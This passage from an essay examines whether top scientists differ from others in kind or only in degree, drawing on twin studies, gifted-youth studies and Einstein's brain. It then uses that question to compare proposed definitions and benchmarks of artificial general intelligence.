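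| Other brother | 28,339 | 112 | 21% |

The study estimated a correlation of 0.78 between identical twins and 0.56 between fraternal twins in whatever puts men into the top group. Since 0.78 is less than twice 0.56, there was no sign of emergenesis. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes a similar result from 11,000 pairs of twins, in which genes mattered about as much for reaching the top 15 per cent as across the whole range. *Nature, nurture, and expertise* found the same for children who were expert readers.

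One weakness of these studies is that people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which makes siblings more alike and could hide the effect of combinations. A more serious weakness is that the top 5 per cent is not very exceptional. If one person in 1,000 had the ten-variant talent, people with it would make up at most a fiftieth of the top group, too few to have much effect on the results. Twin studies can hardly do better, because *Thinking positively* calculates that finding 200 pairs of twins in the top 0.025 per cent would take a population of 80 million. Emergenesis therefore looks wrong as an account of high intelligence, but it could still explain genius. The psychologist Wendy Johnson (2014), in *Creative Genius and Genetics*, thinks less conventional genetic processes are worth considering because the standard genetic and environmental models do not explain creative genius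 well.

If emergenesis is true of some scientists, they can do something most people can't, and practice alone would not close the gap. This is the nearest thing to a difference in kind for which there is a serious genetic theory. But recombination breaks up the combination in nearly every child, so natural selection cannot have shaped it into a mechanism with coordinated parts. More likely, ten ordinary settings of the shared machinery happen to work very well together. Lykken himself thinks the ingredients of genius include high general intelligence and an unusual capacity for long concentration, both of which other people have to a lesser degree.

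### Gifted children and eminent scientists

If exceptional scientists differ from others only in degree, achievement should rise fairly smoothly with ability, even near the top. The best-known evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Its researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 a university entrance test meant for students several years older, then followed the high scorers into middle age.

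Everyone in the main comparison was in roughly the top 1 per cent, but Hsu reports that the highest-scoring subgroup was much more likely than the lowest to earn a doctorate, publish research, get tenure at a research university or obtain a patent. He describes the highest subgroup as 1 in 10,000, but this is probably a mistake, because the top quarter of the top 1 per cent is only 1 in 400. David Lubinski and colleagues did follow 320 children who were closer to 1 in 10,000, and reported in 2001 that they pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

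So there seems to be no level at which extra ability stops helping. That fits a difference of degree, although a comparison of a few large groups could easily miss a small minority who differ in kind. The study also can't show how much the ability itself contributed. Families had to enter their children for the test, and high scorers were invited to fast-paced courses, which may have helped their careers.

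Test scores are also an imperfect way to identify great scientists. In the 1920s Lewis Terman of Stanford University chose about 1,500 children with very high IQs, and as far as Lykken knows, none became a recognised genius. Terman's team also tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley as boys, but they scored too low to be included in the study. Both later won the Nobel Prize in physics.

Alvarez was also one of 64 eminent scientists whom the psychologist Anne Roe tested for a book published in 1952. According to Hsu, their median scores in mathematics and verbal ability were about four standard deviations above average. But the lowest verbal score corresponded to an IQ of about 121, which one person in twelve reaches. The conversion to IQ is rough because Roe had to use a specially made test. Still, if eminent scientists have a different kind of mind, her test did not distinguish them from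 other able people.

### Einstein's brain

Differences in kind might be easier to see in the brain. When Albert Einstein died in 1955, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain, photographed it and cut it into about 240 blocks. The brain weighed 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average for a man.

In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues compared four small areas with the same areas in 11 other men. In one of them, Einstein had more glial cells, which support nerve cells, for each nerve cell. The psychologist Terence Hines later pointed out that the team had made 28 comparisons and found only one significant difference. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be

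1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76 per cent

Sandra Witelson and colleagues reported in 1999 that Einstein's parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning, were 15 per cent wider than normal and lacked a fold that other brains have. A missing fold sounds more like a difference in kind than extra width does, but Dean Falk and colleagues, who obtained more of Harvey's photographs, concluded in 2013 that the fold was there. They did find unusual patterns elsewhere, particularly in the frontal lobes. In the same year, Weiwei Men and colleagues found that the bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of Einstein's brain was thicker in most places than in other men his age.

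Every brain is unusual in some respects, and researchers who know that a brain was Einstein's will tend to connect whatever they find with physics. Some features may also result from what he did. Falk noticed an enlarged area in the region that controls the left hand, which is common in people who, like Einstein, have played the violin since childhood. Nobody has found a structure in Einstein's brain that healthy people generally lack. However, photographs and a few slices of tissue would not show how his nerve cells were connected, so the lack of such a finding is only weak evidence against a difference in kind.

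### When a difference of degree limits what people can understand

Even if all inherited differences are differences of degree, a large one might prevent a person from ever understanding some ideas. Hsu mentions evidence of minimum scores for mastering subjects such as physics and mathematics. He and James Schombert found that University of Oregon students who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the entrance test almost never earned top grades in advanced courses in those subjects. But few students with low scores chose these courses, everyone had to learn at the same pace, and top grades require more than understanding.

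With computers, a slower machine can do everything a faster one can if it has the same memory and enough time. People, however, forget while they are learning. Suppose a student learns *a* new ideas a week and forgets a fraction *f* of everything learned so far. The number the student knows levels off at

a / f

A student who learns 50 ideas a week and forgets 4 per cent of the total each week levels off at 1,250. One who learns 30 a week and forgets at the same rate levels off at 750. If a course requires 1,000 ideas at once, the second student will never be ready for it, even though both have the same mechanisms and differ only in speed. In practice, people can slow their forgetting by reviewing old material, which they remember better each time. But reviewing leaves less of a person's limited lifetime for learning new ideas.

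Memory may set a stricter limit. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked adults to interpret graphs in which several interacting variables had to be considered together. People did well with three variables, worse with four, and no better than chance with five. If some people can manage only two or three at once, they won't be able to follow an explanation that involves four, however slowly the teacher goes.

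A person can store numbers on paper but still has to see how several ideas fit together. Someone can follow every line of a proof, agree with each one and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Combining several ideas into one helps more than writing them down. Physicists do this when they treat the mass and velocity of an object as a single quantity, its momentum. In a 1980 study by K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues, an ordinary student practised for about 230 hours and raised the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to almost 80. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. His memory for letters did not improve, so he had learned a technique for digits without enlarging his memory in general.

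Good teaching can supply such techniques for physics, and this may be why schoolchildren now learn algebra that only scholars once understood. But a learner has to hold the separate parts of a new idea in mind at least once to combine them, so a small enough working memory could still prevent them from understanding it. Two people with the same machinery may therefore differ in what they can ever understand, not only in how long they take.

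A student who lacks only capacity should get further when a teacher breaks an idea into smaller parts, allows more time and lets each part become familiar before adding the next. But if the student lacks a mechanism, they should get stuck at the same point however small the steps are, just as a colour-blind person can't learn to see the difference between two shades by studying them one at a time.

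## Whether a human scientist is a natural general intelligence

Premise 4 is that having the machinery is what makes a mind generally intelligent. It implies that two people with the same machinery are both generally intelligent, even if one has too small a working memory to ever become a physicist. That sounds right for most people who fail physics, but it is harder to accept for someone whose machinery works so badly that they can learn almost nothing.

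### Bensinger's definition

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, defines general intelligence by its machinery. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), he introduced the term "STEM-level AGI" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics) for the kind of artificial general intelligence he expects to be catastrophic. Such a system has the "basic mental machinery" to reason about every hard science roughly as well as a human. It might still fail at physics because it isn't familiar with the field, as many clever people do. In a note to his earlier MIRI post, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he writes that brains can likewise have all the machinery for a science without the knowledge to do it well.

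One reader asked whether a human would then count as a "natural general intelligence". Bensinger replied that he tends to think so. He wrote that top scientists aren't a separate species, so they could hardly be born with complicated basic machinery that most people lack, and that a mutation can remove such machinery in one generation but can't add it. This is a short version of the argument for the interim conclusion. He also said that by his definition at least some humans are STEM-level in any case. That weaker claim doesn't depend on genetics, because people who do hard science at a human level must have whatever that requires.

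The reader also asked which humans the machine has to match. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5 per cent of Americans with science PhDs. He guessed that Americans with those PhDs are roughly the top 1 per cent in scientific ability, which makes his standard about one American in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.01). Very few people perform at that level, even though nearly everyone has the machinery he describes.

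He admits in another note that "basic mental machinery" is vague, and offers an alternative based on performance: an AI is STEM-level if it can match smart humans at all the work they do in one hard science. As a definition of natural general intelligence, this would exclude almost everyone, including most Nobel laureates. A chemist who designs new drugs, for example, usually can't do the work of one who studies the atmosphere.

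### Machinery, learning and performance

A healthy woman who has lived all her life in a desert can't swim. She could learn in a few weeks, because she already has the limbs, the sense of balance and the brain that swimming requires. Three separate things are true or false of her:

- She has the machinery for swimming.
- She could learn to swim, given lessons, water and time.
- She can swim now.

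Anyone who can swim now was able to learn, and anyone who was able to learn had the necessary machinery, but neither inference works in reverse. Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *On the Soul*, using literacy as his example. Someone may be literate only in the sense that humans are the kind of creature that can learn letters, because they have learned them, or because they are reading a particular letter A at this moment.

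General intelligence is a capacity to learn and reason, so whether a person has it depends mainly on what they could learn. Judging people by what they can do now would be too strict, since it would exclude anyone who hasn't yet had lessons. Judging them only by whether they have the usual mechanisms would be too lenient. A man could have all of those mechanisms but hold only one item at a time in working memory and forget each day's learning overnight. He would never learn to read or play cards, so having the mechanisms would not make him generally intelligent.

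Premise 4, as restated, is that people whose inherited machinery works well enough can learn in a very wide range of fields, and that this makes them generally intelligent.

Genetics can't settle how many people's machinery works "well enough", but ordinary life provides plenty of evidence. Most adults who take driving lessons learn to drive, although humans evolved without having to judge gaps in traffic at 100 kilometres an hour. People also learn to use phones, fill in tax forms and follow the offside rule. General intelligence doesn't require the ability to learn everything, just as someone can be widely travelled without having been to Peru. A person may therefore be permanently unable to learn university physics and still be generally intelligent.

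### What is true of humans and what is true of each human

Some sentences about a species describe what is normal for it, or for some of its members at some stage of life. "Humans walk upright" is true, although babies can't and some adults never could. "Ducks lay eggs" is also true, although only females lay them. "Humans have walked on the Moon" differs from both because its truth depends on just twelve people.

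"Humans can do quantum mechanics" is more like the sentence about the Moon than the one about walking. It is true because some people can do it, and it doesn't follow that any particular person could learn to. Proponents of the argument from shared machinery try to support that further claim by showing that nearly everyone has inherited the mechanisms that quantum mechanics requires.

Its conclusion is about proportions, so it can't settle individual cases. If 99 per cent of people have working machinery, a stranger on a train almost certainly does, but we can't infer from that figure whether a child known to have two broken copies of KDM5B does. Belonging to a species whose members usually have a capacity also doesn't give a person that capacity, just as being a duck doesn't enable a drake to lay eggs.

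### Infants

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a baby chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald. Gua was soon better than Donald at obeying spoken requests and eating with a spoon, but she never learned to talk, and Donald grew up to be a doctor. Anyone who judged general intelligence by their performance in the first few months could have wrongly picked Gua over Donald.

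Bensinger discusses a similar case in his notes, that of a very young John von Neumann. The child would have lacked some of the basic machinery for science, but he had what Bensinger calls "meta-machinery", which would become the rest through normal development and learning. Bensinger doubts that there is a sharp line between machinery and meta-machinery, since even the adult von Neumann presumably kept improving how he solved problems.

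Meta-machinery alone is not enough for general intelligence, however. A fertilised egg has it, because the egg will normally develop into someone who can do science, but the egg can't learn anything. A newborn can learn, though not yet in a very wide range of fields. It is most accurate to say that a newborn is developing general intelligence, and that there is no particular day on which this process is complete.

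### Adults without schooling, and scientists with gaps

A healthy adult who never went to school is a much easier case. Luria's villagers did badly on his syllogisms, but people from similar villages solved nearly all of them after a little schooling. So the villagers could probably have learned to solve them too, and they had already learned a great deal about farming, trade and one another. Some of them may have been too old to master physics, but the same is true of many educated older people, such as retired lawyers.

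A physicist might live in Tokyo for ten years, take Japanese lessons throughout, and still barely be able to order a coffee in the language. She learned her first language normally, so she probably isn't missing the machinery for language. Even if she were missing something, a single gap would not make her abilities narrow. Johnson reports a similar point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose severe physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

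The neurologist Oliver Sacks described twins who could name the day of the week for any date across tens of thousands of years but couldn't reliably add two numbers. Their skill was extraordinary but very narrow. A physicist who could learn nothing except physics would not be generally intelligent either, however many discoveries she made. Real physicists are generally intelligent because they also learned to talk, cook, drive and understand jokes. Their physics is further evidence of this wide capacity, but they would have had it even if they had become plumbers.

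### Severe genetic disability

Some people with severe intellectual disability never learn to speak or to look after themselves. If a mutation has damaged their machinery so badly that they can learn in only a few areas, they do not have general intelligence in this sense.

A diagnosis of intellectual disability is not enough to show that someone lacks the machinery of general intelligence. Most people with an intellectual disability have a mild one, and they learn to read, work and use computers. Pablo Pineda, a Spanish actor with Down's syndrome, has a university degree in educational psychology.

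A person's genes may not settle whether they are a natural general intelligence either. People with phenylketonuria (PKU) have mutations that stop them from properly breaking down a substance found in most protein. It builds up in the blood and usually causes severe disability in untreated children, but those who follow a special diet from soon after birth generally develop normally. Two children with the same mutations may therefore develop very different minds, and the term has to apply to the mind that developed.

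An illness might also keep a mind from learning anything even though all its mechanisms are intact. If a cure would let the person start learning at once, it seems fairer to say that the illness blocks the capacity than that the capacity is missing. Similarly, packing a glass in foam protects it from breaking but doesn't make it less fragile.

A person's worth and rights don't depend on whether they have general intelligence, a term that describes the range of things a mind can learn. A newborn who can't yet learn arithmetic has the same right to life as a professor, and so does a person who will never learn it. Both the newborn and that person can suffer, enjoy things and love other people.

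### Scientists who work only with others

A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, lists 5,154 authors. None of them could have built the detectors, run the accelerator and analysed the collisions alone. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) observes that the intelligence we attribute to one person depends on teaching, institutions and incentives. The general intelligence may therefore belong to the group.

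Although the group made the measurement, each author could leave physics and learn to sail, run a shop or bring up a child, and that capacity belongs to the individual. A group can also be more general than its members. A hundred people who could each learn only one thing might together run a small town, although none of them would be generally intelligent.

Bensinger offers another test, though not as a strict definition. He thinks a million chimpanzees would never build a superintelligence, even with billions of years, unless selection altered their minds, but that top human scientists would build one given enough time. The test compares what groups from two species could achieve over many lifetimes, so it can't show what any one scientist could learn in a single life.

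Needing help also doesn't make someone's capacity less real. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that humans can achieve their goals in very few environments, and that almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Scientists need colleagues as well as air and food, and we judge their capacity by what they can learn under normal human conditions, which include other people.

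### The case that no human is general

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that humans are not general intelligences. The paper defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. AI programs have learned to estimate a person's face from a recording of their voice, and to tell from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes. Yampolskiy thinks unaided humans can't learn to do these things efficiently, so by his definition humans aren't general.

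He borrows another example from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order. The signals would contain the same information, but LeCun is certain that the patient would never see as well as other people, even if the operation were done in infancy. The visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the image. People can get used to goggles that turn everything upside down, because the goggles keep neighbouring points together. A computer program that made no assumptions about which fibres were neighbours would learn equally well from either arrangement of the fibres.

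Human reasoning has similar biases. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that when people have to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

These examples show that the human mind has limits, some of them surprising. But they show that humans aren't general only in Yampolskiy's strict sense, which requires the ability to learn everything that any other agent can. No known mind is general in that sense. Yampolskiy also recognises a weaker kind of generality, within a limited set of fields. The set can be infinite and still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out the odd ones. But he says that mice and dolphins are general in this weaker sense too. The argument about scientists needs a sense in between, which requires a very wide range of fields but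 not all of them.

He also thinks humans differ in generality, because only a tiny number can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. But this is a fact about performance. Most people have never tried to do such research, and many who couldn't do it can still learn in a very wide range of other fields.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attack on the idea. The paper argues that people define generality in human terms and then cite humans as the perfect example of it. It says humans are very good at adapting to tasks that mattered in our evolution but can't reach a high level in many others. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him, so the paper concludes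 that he is good at chess only by human standards. It urges AI researchers to give up on generality and aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at particular tasks. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that if humans had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

But a person who loses to a gadget at chess can still learn the game in an afternoon and become quite good in a year, while the gadget can't learn anything else. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many researchers reply in a similar way, saying that humans can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with "machine savants" such as calculators. Chess is also a strange example of a task that evolution prepared us for.

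In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly answered LeCun, who had called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but made two arguments for calling the brain general.

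One argument was that brains are approximately Turing machines, imaginary devices that read and write symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any computation a computer can. Hassabis thinks such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention.

The reply is a good one. With enough paper, a patient person could work through a chess program by hand without understanding chess. But if the program takes a billion steps a second, and the person completes one step a second without sleeping, they need about 32 years to reproduce one second of its calculations. Some very simple systems can also, in principle, carry out any computation. One is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a few rules, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

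Hassabis's other argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is much better evidence because it concerns what people with ordinary limits have done in fields their ancestors never encountered, which is what general intelligence is supposed to explain.

### General does not mean universal

General intelligence covers a great many fields but not all of them, much as a general store stocks a wide range of goods but not everything. MIRI's post says that human brains aren't perfectly general. It also treats generality as a matter of degree, noting that the game-playing program AlphaZero is more general than its predecessor, AlphaGo.

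Goldfeder and colleagues object that people can handle only an infinitesimal share of all possible problems, but the same is true of every mind and machine. Suppose the task is to learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of 20 yes-or-no facts. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a million separate answers. A mind that could learn every useful rule could still learn only a minute share of the possible rules.

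The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. As Chollet notes in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, but the problems that come up in our universe are a special selection. For instance, objects usually affect what is near them, and the same laws hold in different places. A mind that can learn from such regularities can be useful in physics, cooking and politics, even if it has no special talent for learning rules that have no pattern.

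The objection that the standard is circular is stronger. The definition of general intelligence as the capacity to learn in a very wide range of fields doesn't mention humans, and an octopus could meet it, but people decide which fields count. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that there is no neutral way to weigh different goals and environments against one another, and that general intelligence is a matter of degree along many dimensions. It says that apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling. If so, the line between general and not general is partly a convention. Even so, humans can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees can, on almost any reasonable way of counting.

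### Does nearly everyone have it?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks general intelligence is a particular algorithm that a mind either has or lacks, and that nearly all humans have it. He thinks they differ from a superintelligence because the brain limits how much computing the algorithm can do. His main evidence is that nobody has found anything in the universe that humans can't model. He says that if general intelligence didn't exist, we would sometimes see an octopus do something that clearly benefited it and be fundamentally unable to work out how.

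One critic replied that the underlying abilities probably vary continuously, even if there is a threshold beyond which a mind can in principle model anything. LeCun's more damaging objection, in Yampolskiy, is that we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, so we might not notice if there were many of them. The mathematician Richard Hamming suggested that there may be thoughts we cannot think, just as there are smells only dogs can smell.

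Ruthenis's evidence also concerns what humans have understood together. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly without hitting things, and nobody could explain how until about 1940, when Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed that bats navigate by the echoes of their own calls. Their discovery supports the claim that humans can understand bats, but to show that nearly every human could have worked it out, Ruthenis needs the argument from shared machinery. He also allows that working memory limits what a person can model, so two people could both have his algorithm even if only one could ever follow an explanation with four interacting variables.

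## What follows for defining general intelligence in machines

If general intelligence were a single algorithm, as Ruthenis thinks, an engineer could check whether a machine had it by looking for that algorithm. Nobody has isolated one, so people compare machines with humans instead, and they have to decide which humans to choose for the comparison.

### Which humans set the standard

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at what one well-educated adult can typically do, not the combined skills of all educated people. It lists ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, based on a theory that psychologists developed from about a century of human test scores. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total, and a machine that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023)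 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Some humans would fall short of it. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books. But seeing and hearing make up a fifth of the score, so she could not have scored more than 80 per cent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, though his IQ remained above average. He could in principle have scored 90 per cent. If general intelligence is a capacity to learn in many fields, Keller plainly had it and Molaison had lost much of it, yet Molaison could have scored higher.

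An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to correct this with a family of means. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, then

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more, and at p = 0 the result is the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24 per cent.

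A single zero would make the result zero for every p of 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times smaller would cut GPT-5's result at p = 0 by about a fifth, even though GPT-5 itself would be unchanged. Keller also fares even worse under this method. With zeros for seeing and hearing and full marks for everything else, she would get about 28 per cent, hardly more than GPT-5.

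*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school instead of with one ideal adult. Machines and people would take the same tests, and the researchers would report what percentage of the people a machine outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. The sample would exclude people with less schooling, including most of Luria's villagers, because many real tasks need skills that people usually develop through formal education.

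Burnell and colleagues describe a machine that beats the median person on all ten faculties and one that reaches the top 1 per cent on all ten, but they don't set a pass mark. Few people would meet either standard. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 is above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 is in the top 1 per cent on all of them.

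"Human level" therefore depends heavily on which humans take the test. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use everyone in the world. If p is the share of the world's population that could do a task, its difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a task that one person in ten can do has a difficulty of 1, and a task that one in 1,000 can do has a difficulty of 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate from test-takers' results how the whole world would do. They checked this method by predicting a whole group's results from the results of part of the group, which doesn't show that the method works for people unlike anyone in the data.

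Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they ask no more of machines than we ask of individual people. Of their three tiers of evidence, only the top one includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, and according to Johnson they think models already meet the other two. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that it is inconsistent for the group to define general intelligence by what humans can do, but accuse critics of a bias towards humans for saying that this includes controlling a body.

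### A high bar and a low bar

A standard set at the level of top scientists excludes nearly all humans. For example, only about one American in 2,000 would meet Bensinger's tentative standard for machines. If that standard defined general intelligence, most surgeons and novelists would not count as generally intelligent.

The obvious alternative, a standard that almost every healthy adult can meet, would be a poor guide to whether AI will soon speed up science or design a more powerful AI. A machine could meet it by holding a conversation, learning a new card game and picking up a simple job, for example, and still be unable to do research.

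Clearing a low bar for general intelligence is better evidence of research ability in a human population than in an AI model. A large population of people who can clear it will include some who can do research, because people vary around a shared design and some of them spend decades studying. A million copies of one AI model don't vary in this way. If the model can't do research, the copies probably can't either, unless they can learn from experience or make up for one another's weaknesses.

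The simplest solution is to use two terms. "General intelligence" can keep the low bar, which fits how we talk about people, and the ability to do research can have its own tests and its own name, such as Bensinger's "STEM-level AGI". The drawback is that it becomes much less exciting to announce that a machine has general intelligence.

### Why a neighbour needs less testing than a machine

Chen's group complains that people demand more evidence of understanding from machines than from each other. We judge whether a neighbour understands something by listening to what they say and watching how they solve problems, without looking inside their head. The group thinks we should judge machines the same way.

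The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, replies that knowing a speaker is human is evidence. In principle, a table that listed a good answer to every possible question could pass any written test without being intelligent. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough, and we have to consider what produced it.

The argument from shared machinery explains why Maudlin's reply works. A few sentences from a neighbour are good evidence of general intelligence because nearly everyone who talks like that also has the rest of the human machinery. Nobody knows what other machinery a computer has when it produces the same sentences. Similarly, a buyer can learn a lot from a short drive in a common second-hand car, because thousands of other cars have the same brakes and gearbox. The same drive in a home-made car is much weaker evidence of how it will behave on ice.

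This justifies asking machines for more evidence, but not holding them to a higher standard. The machine and the neighbour may need the same abilities, but we have to test more of the machine's directly.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to Chen's group on different grounds. We know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of a text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour well enough without any intelligence, and that to show otherwise we would need behaviour it could not fully explain. But an intelligent machine would fail that test if its designers understood how it worked. A human would also fail if neuroscientists one day explained everything the person says by the activity of nerve cells. That explanation would not make the person any less intelligent.

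### Whether a machine's abilities go together

People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is the pattern behind the g factor. An IQ test can therefore cover a few kinds of puzzle and still give some indication of a person's other abilities. The evidence for this pattern comes from people who share one design. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from humans can't show whether the same test items measure the same thing in a machine.

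The scores of AI models do go together, and more closely than those of humans. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined 19 models that had all taken the same five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One common factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical human data. Looking at a wider set of tests, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on one test and another. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

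Much of this is probably due to newer models being better at everything. If a researcher tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, spelling would correlate strongly with throwing a ball, even if the two were unrelated among children of the same age. When Krakauer corrected for release date, the common factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. But most of these models have similar designs, have learned from similar text, and come from companies that compete on the same tests. The pattern may therefore reflect how companies currently build AI more than it reflects intelligence.

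The common factor also seems to be changing. On four of the tests, its share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The 64 per cent figure comes from only four models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large factor and a much smaller one, which separates models good at long tasks from models good at vision and mathematics.

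Krakauer sees specialisation underneath the common factor because, after removing that factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are negative and the average is −0.24. These negative correlations are weaker evidence of specialisation than they look. The tests contribute about equally to the common factor, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally must have an average correlation of −1/4, whether or not the models specialise.

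### Open problems and office work

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. By September 2026, a newer model was helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Yet two months earlier, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) listed workplace tasks and household chores among the things humans did better. Its workplace figures came from a 2024 study, so the newest models may have narrowed that gap.

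One likely reason for this unevenness is that a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but no program can reliably check whether a report has picked out the right finding. When an AI works on a proof, it can therefore try a huge number of approaches and find out which ones work.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel contrast "familiar intelligence", which has roughly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, with "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that a machine may make silly mistakes and still have general intelligence, or excel at one kind of task without having it.

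We assume that any human who can do research in physics can also learn to do ordinary office work, but a strange intelligence may clear the high bar in one area and miss the low bar in another. Combining its abilities into a single score doesn't help much, because the ranking of machines depends on how each ability is weighted. Suppose machine A scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in planning, while machine B scores 60 and 70. If both skills count equally, A ranks higher, with 67.5 to B's 65. If planning counts for 70 per cent, B ranks higher, with 67 to A's 56.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is the right one.

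The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its reply to Chen's group. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities, so there is no simple answer to whether AI has it. That is reasonable if the question is whether machines match humans. A narrower question is whether a machine can learn in a very wide range of fields, which it could do without matching humans in all of them.

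### Measuring generality separately

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that separates how general a test-taker is from how capable it is. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the test-taker can do. Its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A perfectly general test-taker does every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. The measure compares everyone else with this ideal:

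spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

The table shows three imaginary test-takers who face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Test-taker | Tasks it can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 4, none above | 4 | 0 | infinite |
| B | All up to 3, half of those from 3 to 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40 per cent at every difficulty | 4 | 4.9 | 0.2 |

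All three are equally capable. C can do some very hard tasks that A and B can't, but it fails 60 per cent of the easiest ones. Unlike the g factor, this measure can be applied to a single mind without comparing it to others. A machine can also be general without being clever, such as an assistant that reliably does many simple things. On one set of tasks, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that the machines they tested were more general than the humans.

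The weak point is the difficulty scale. Most people would find writing a decent report far easier than proving a difficult theorem, so on a human scale a machine that can do only the proof looks a lot like C. But if difficulty meant how hard it is for a computer to check the answer, the report would be the harder task, and the same machine might look like A. The choice of scale can therefore reintroduce the human standard. The measure also usually covers only current ability, so using it for general intelligence in this sense would require tasks that test learning.

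### Machines don't inherit by recombination

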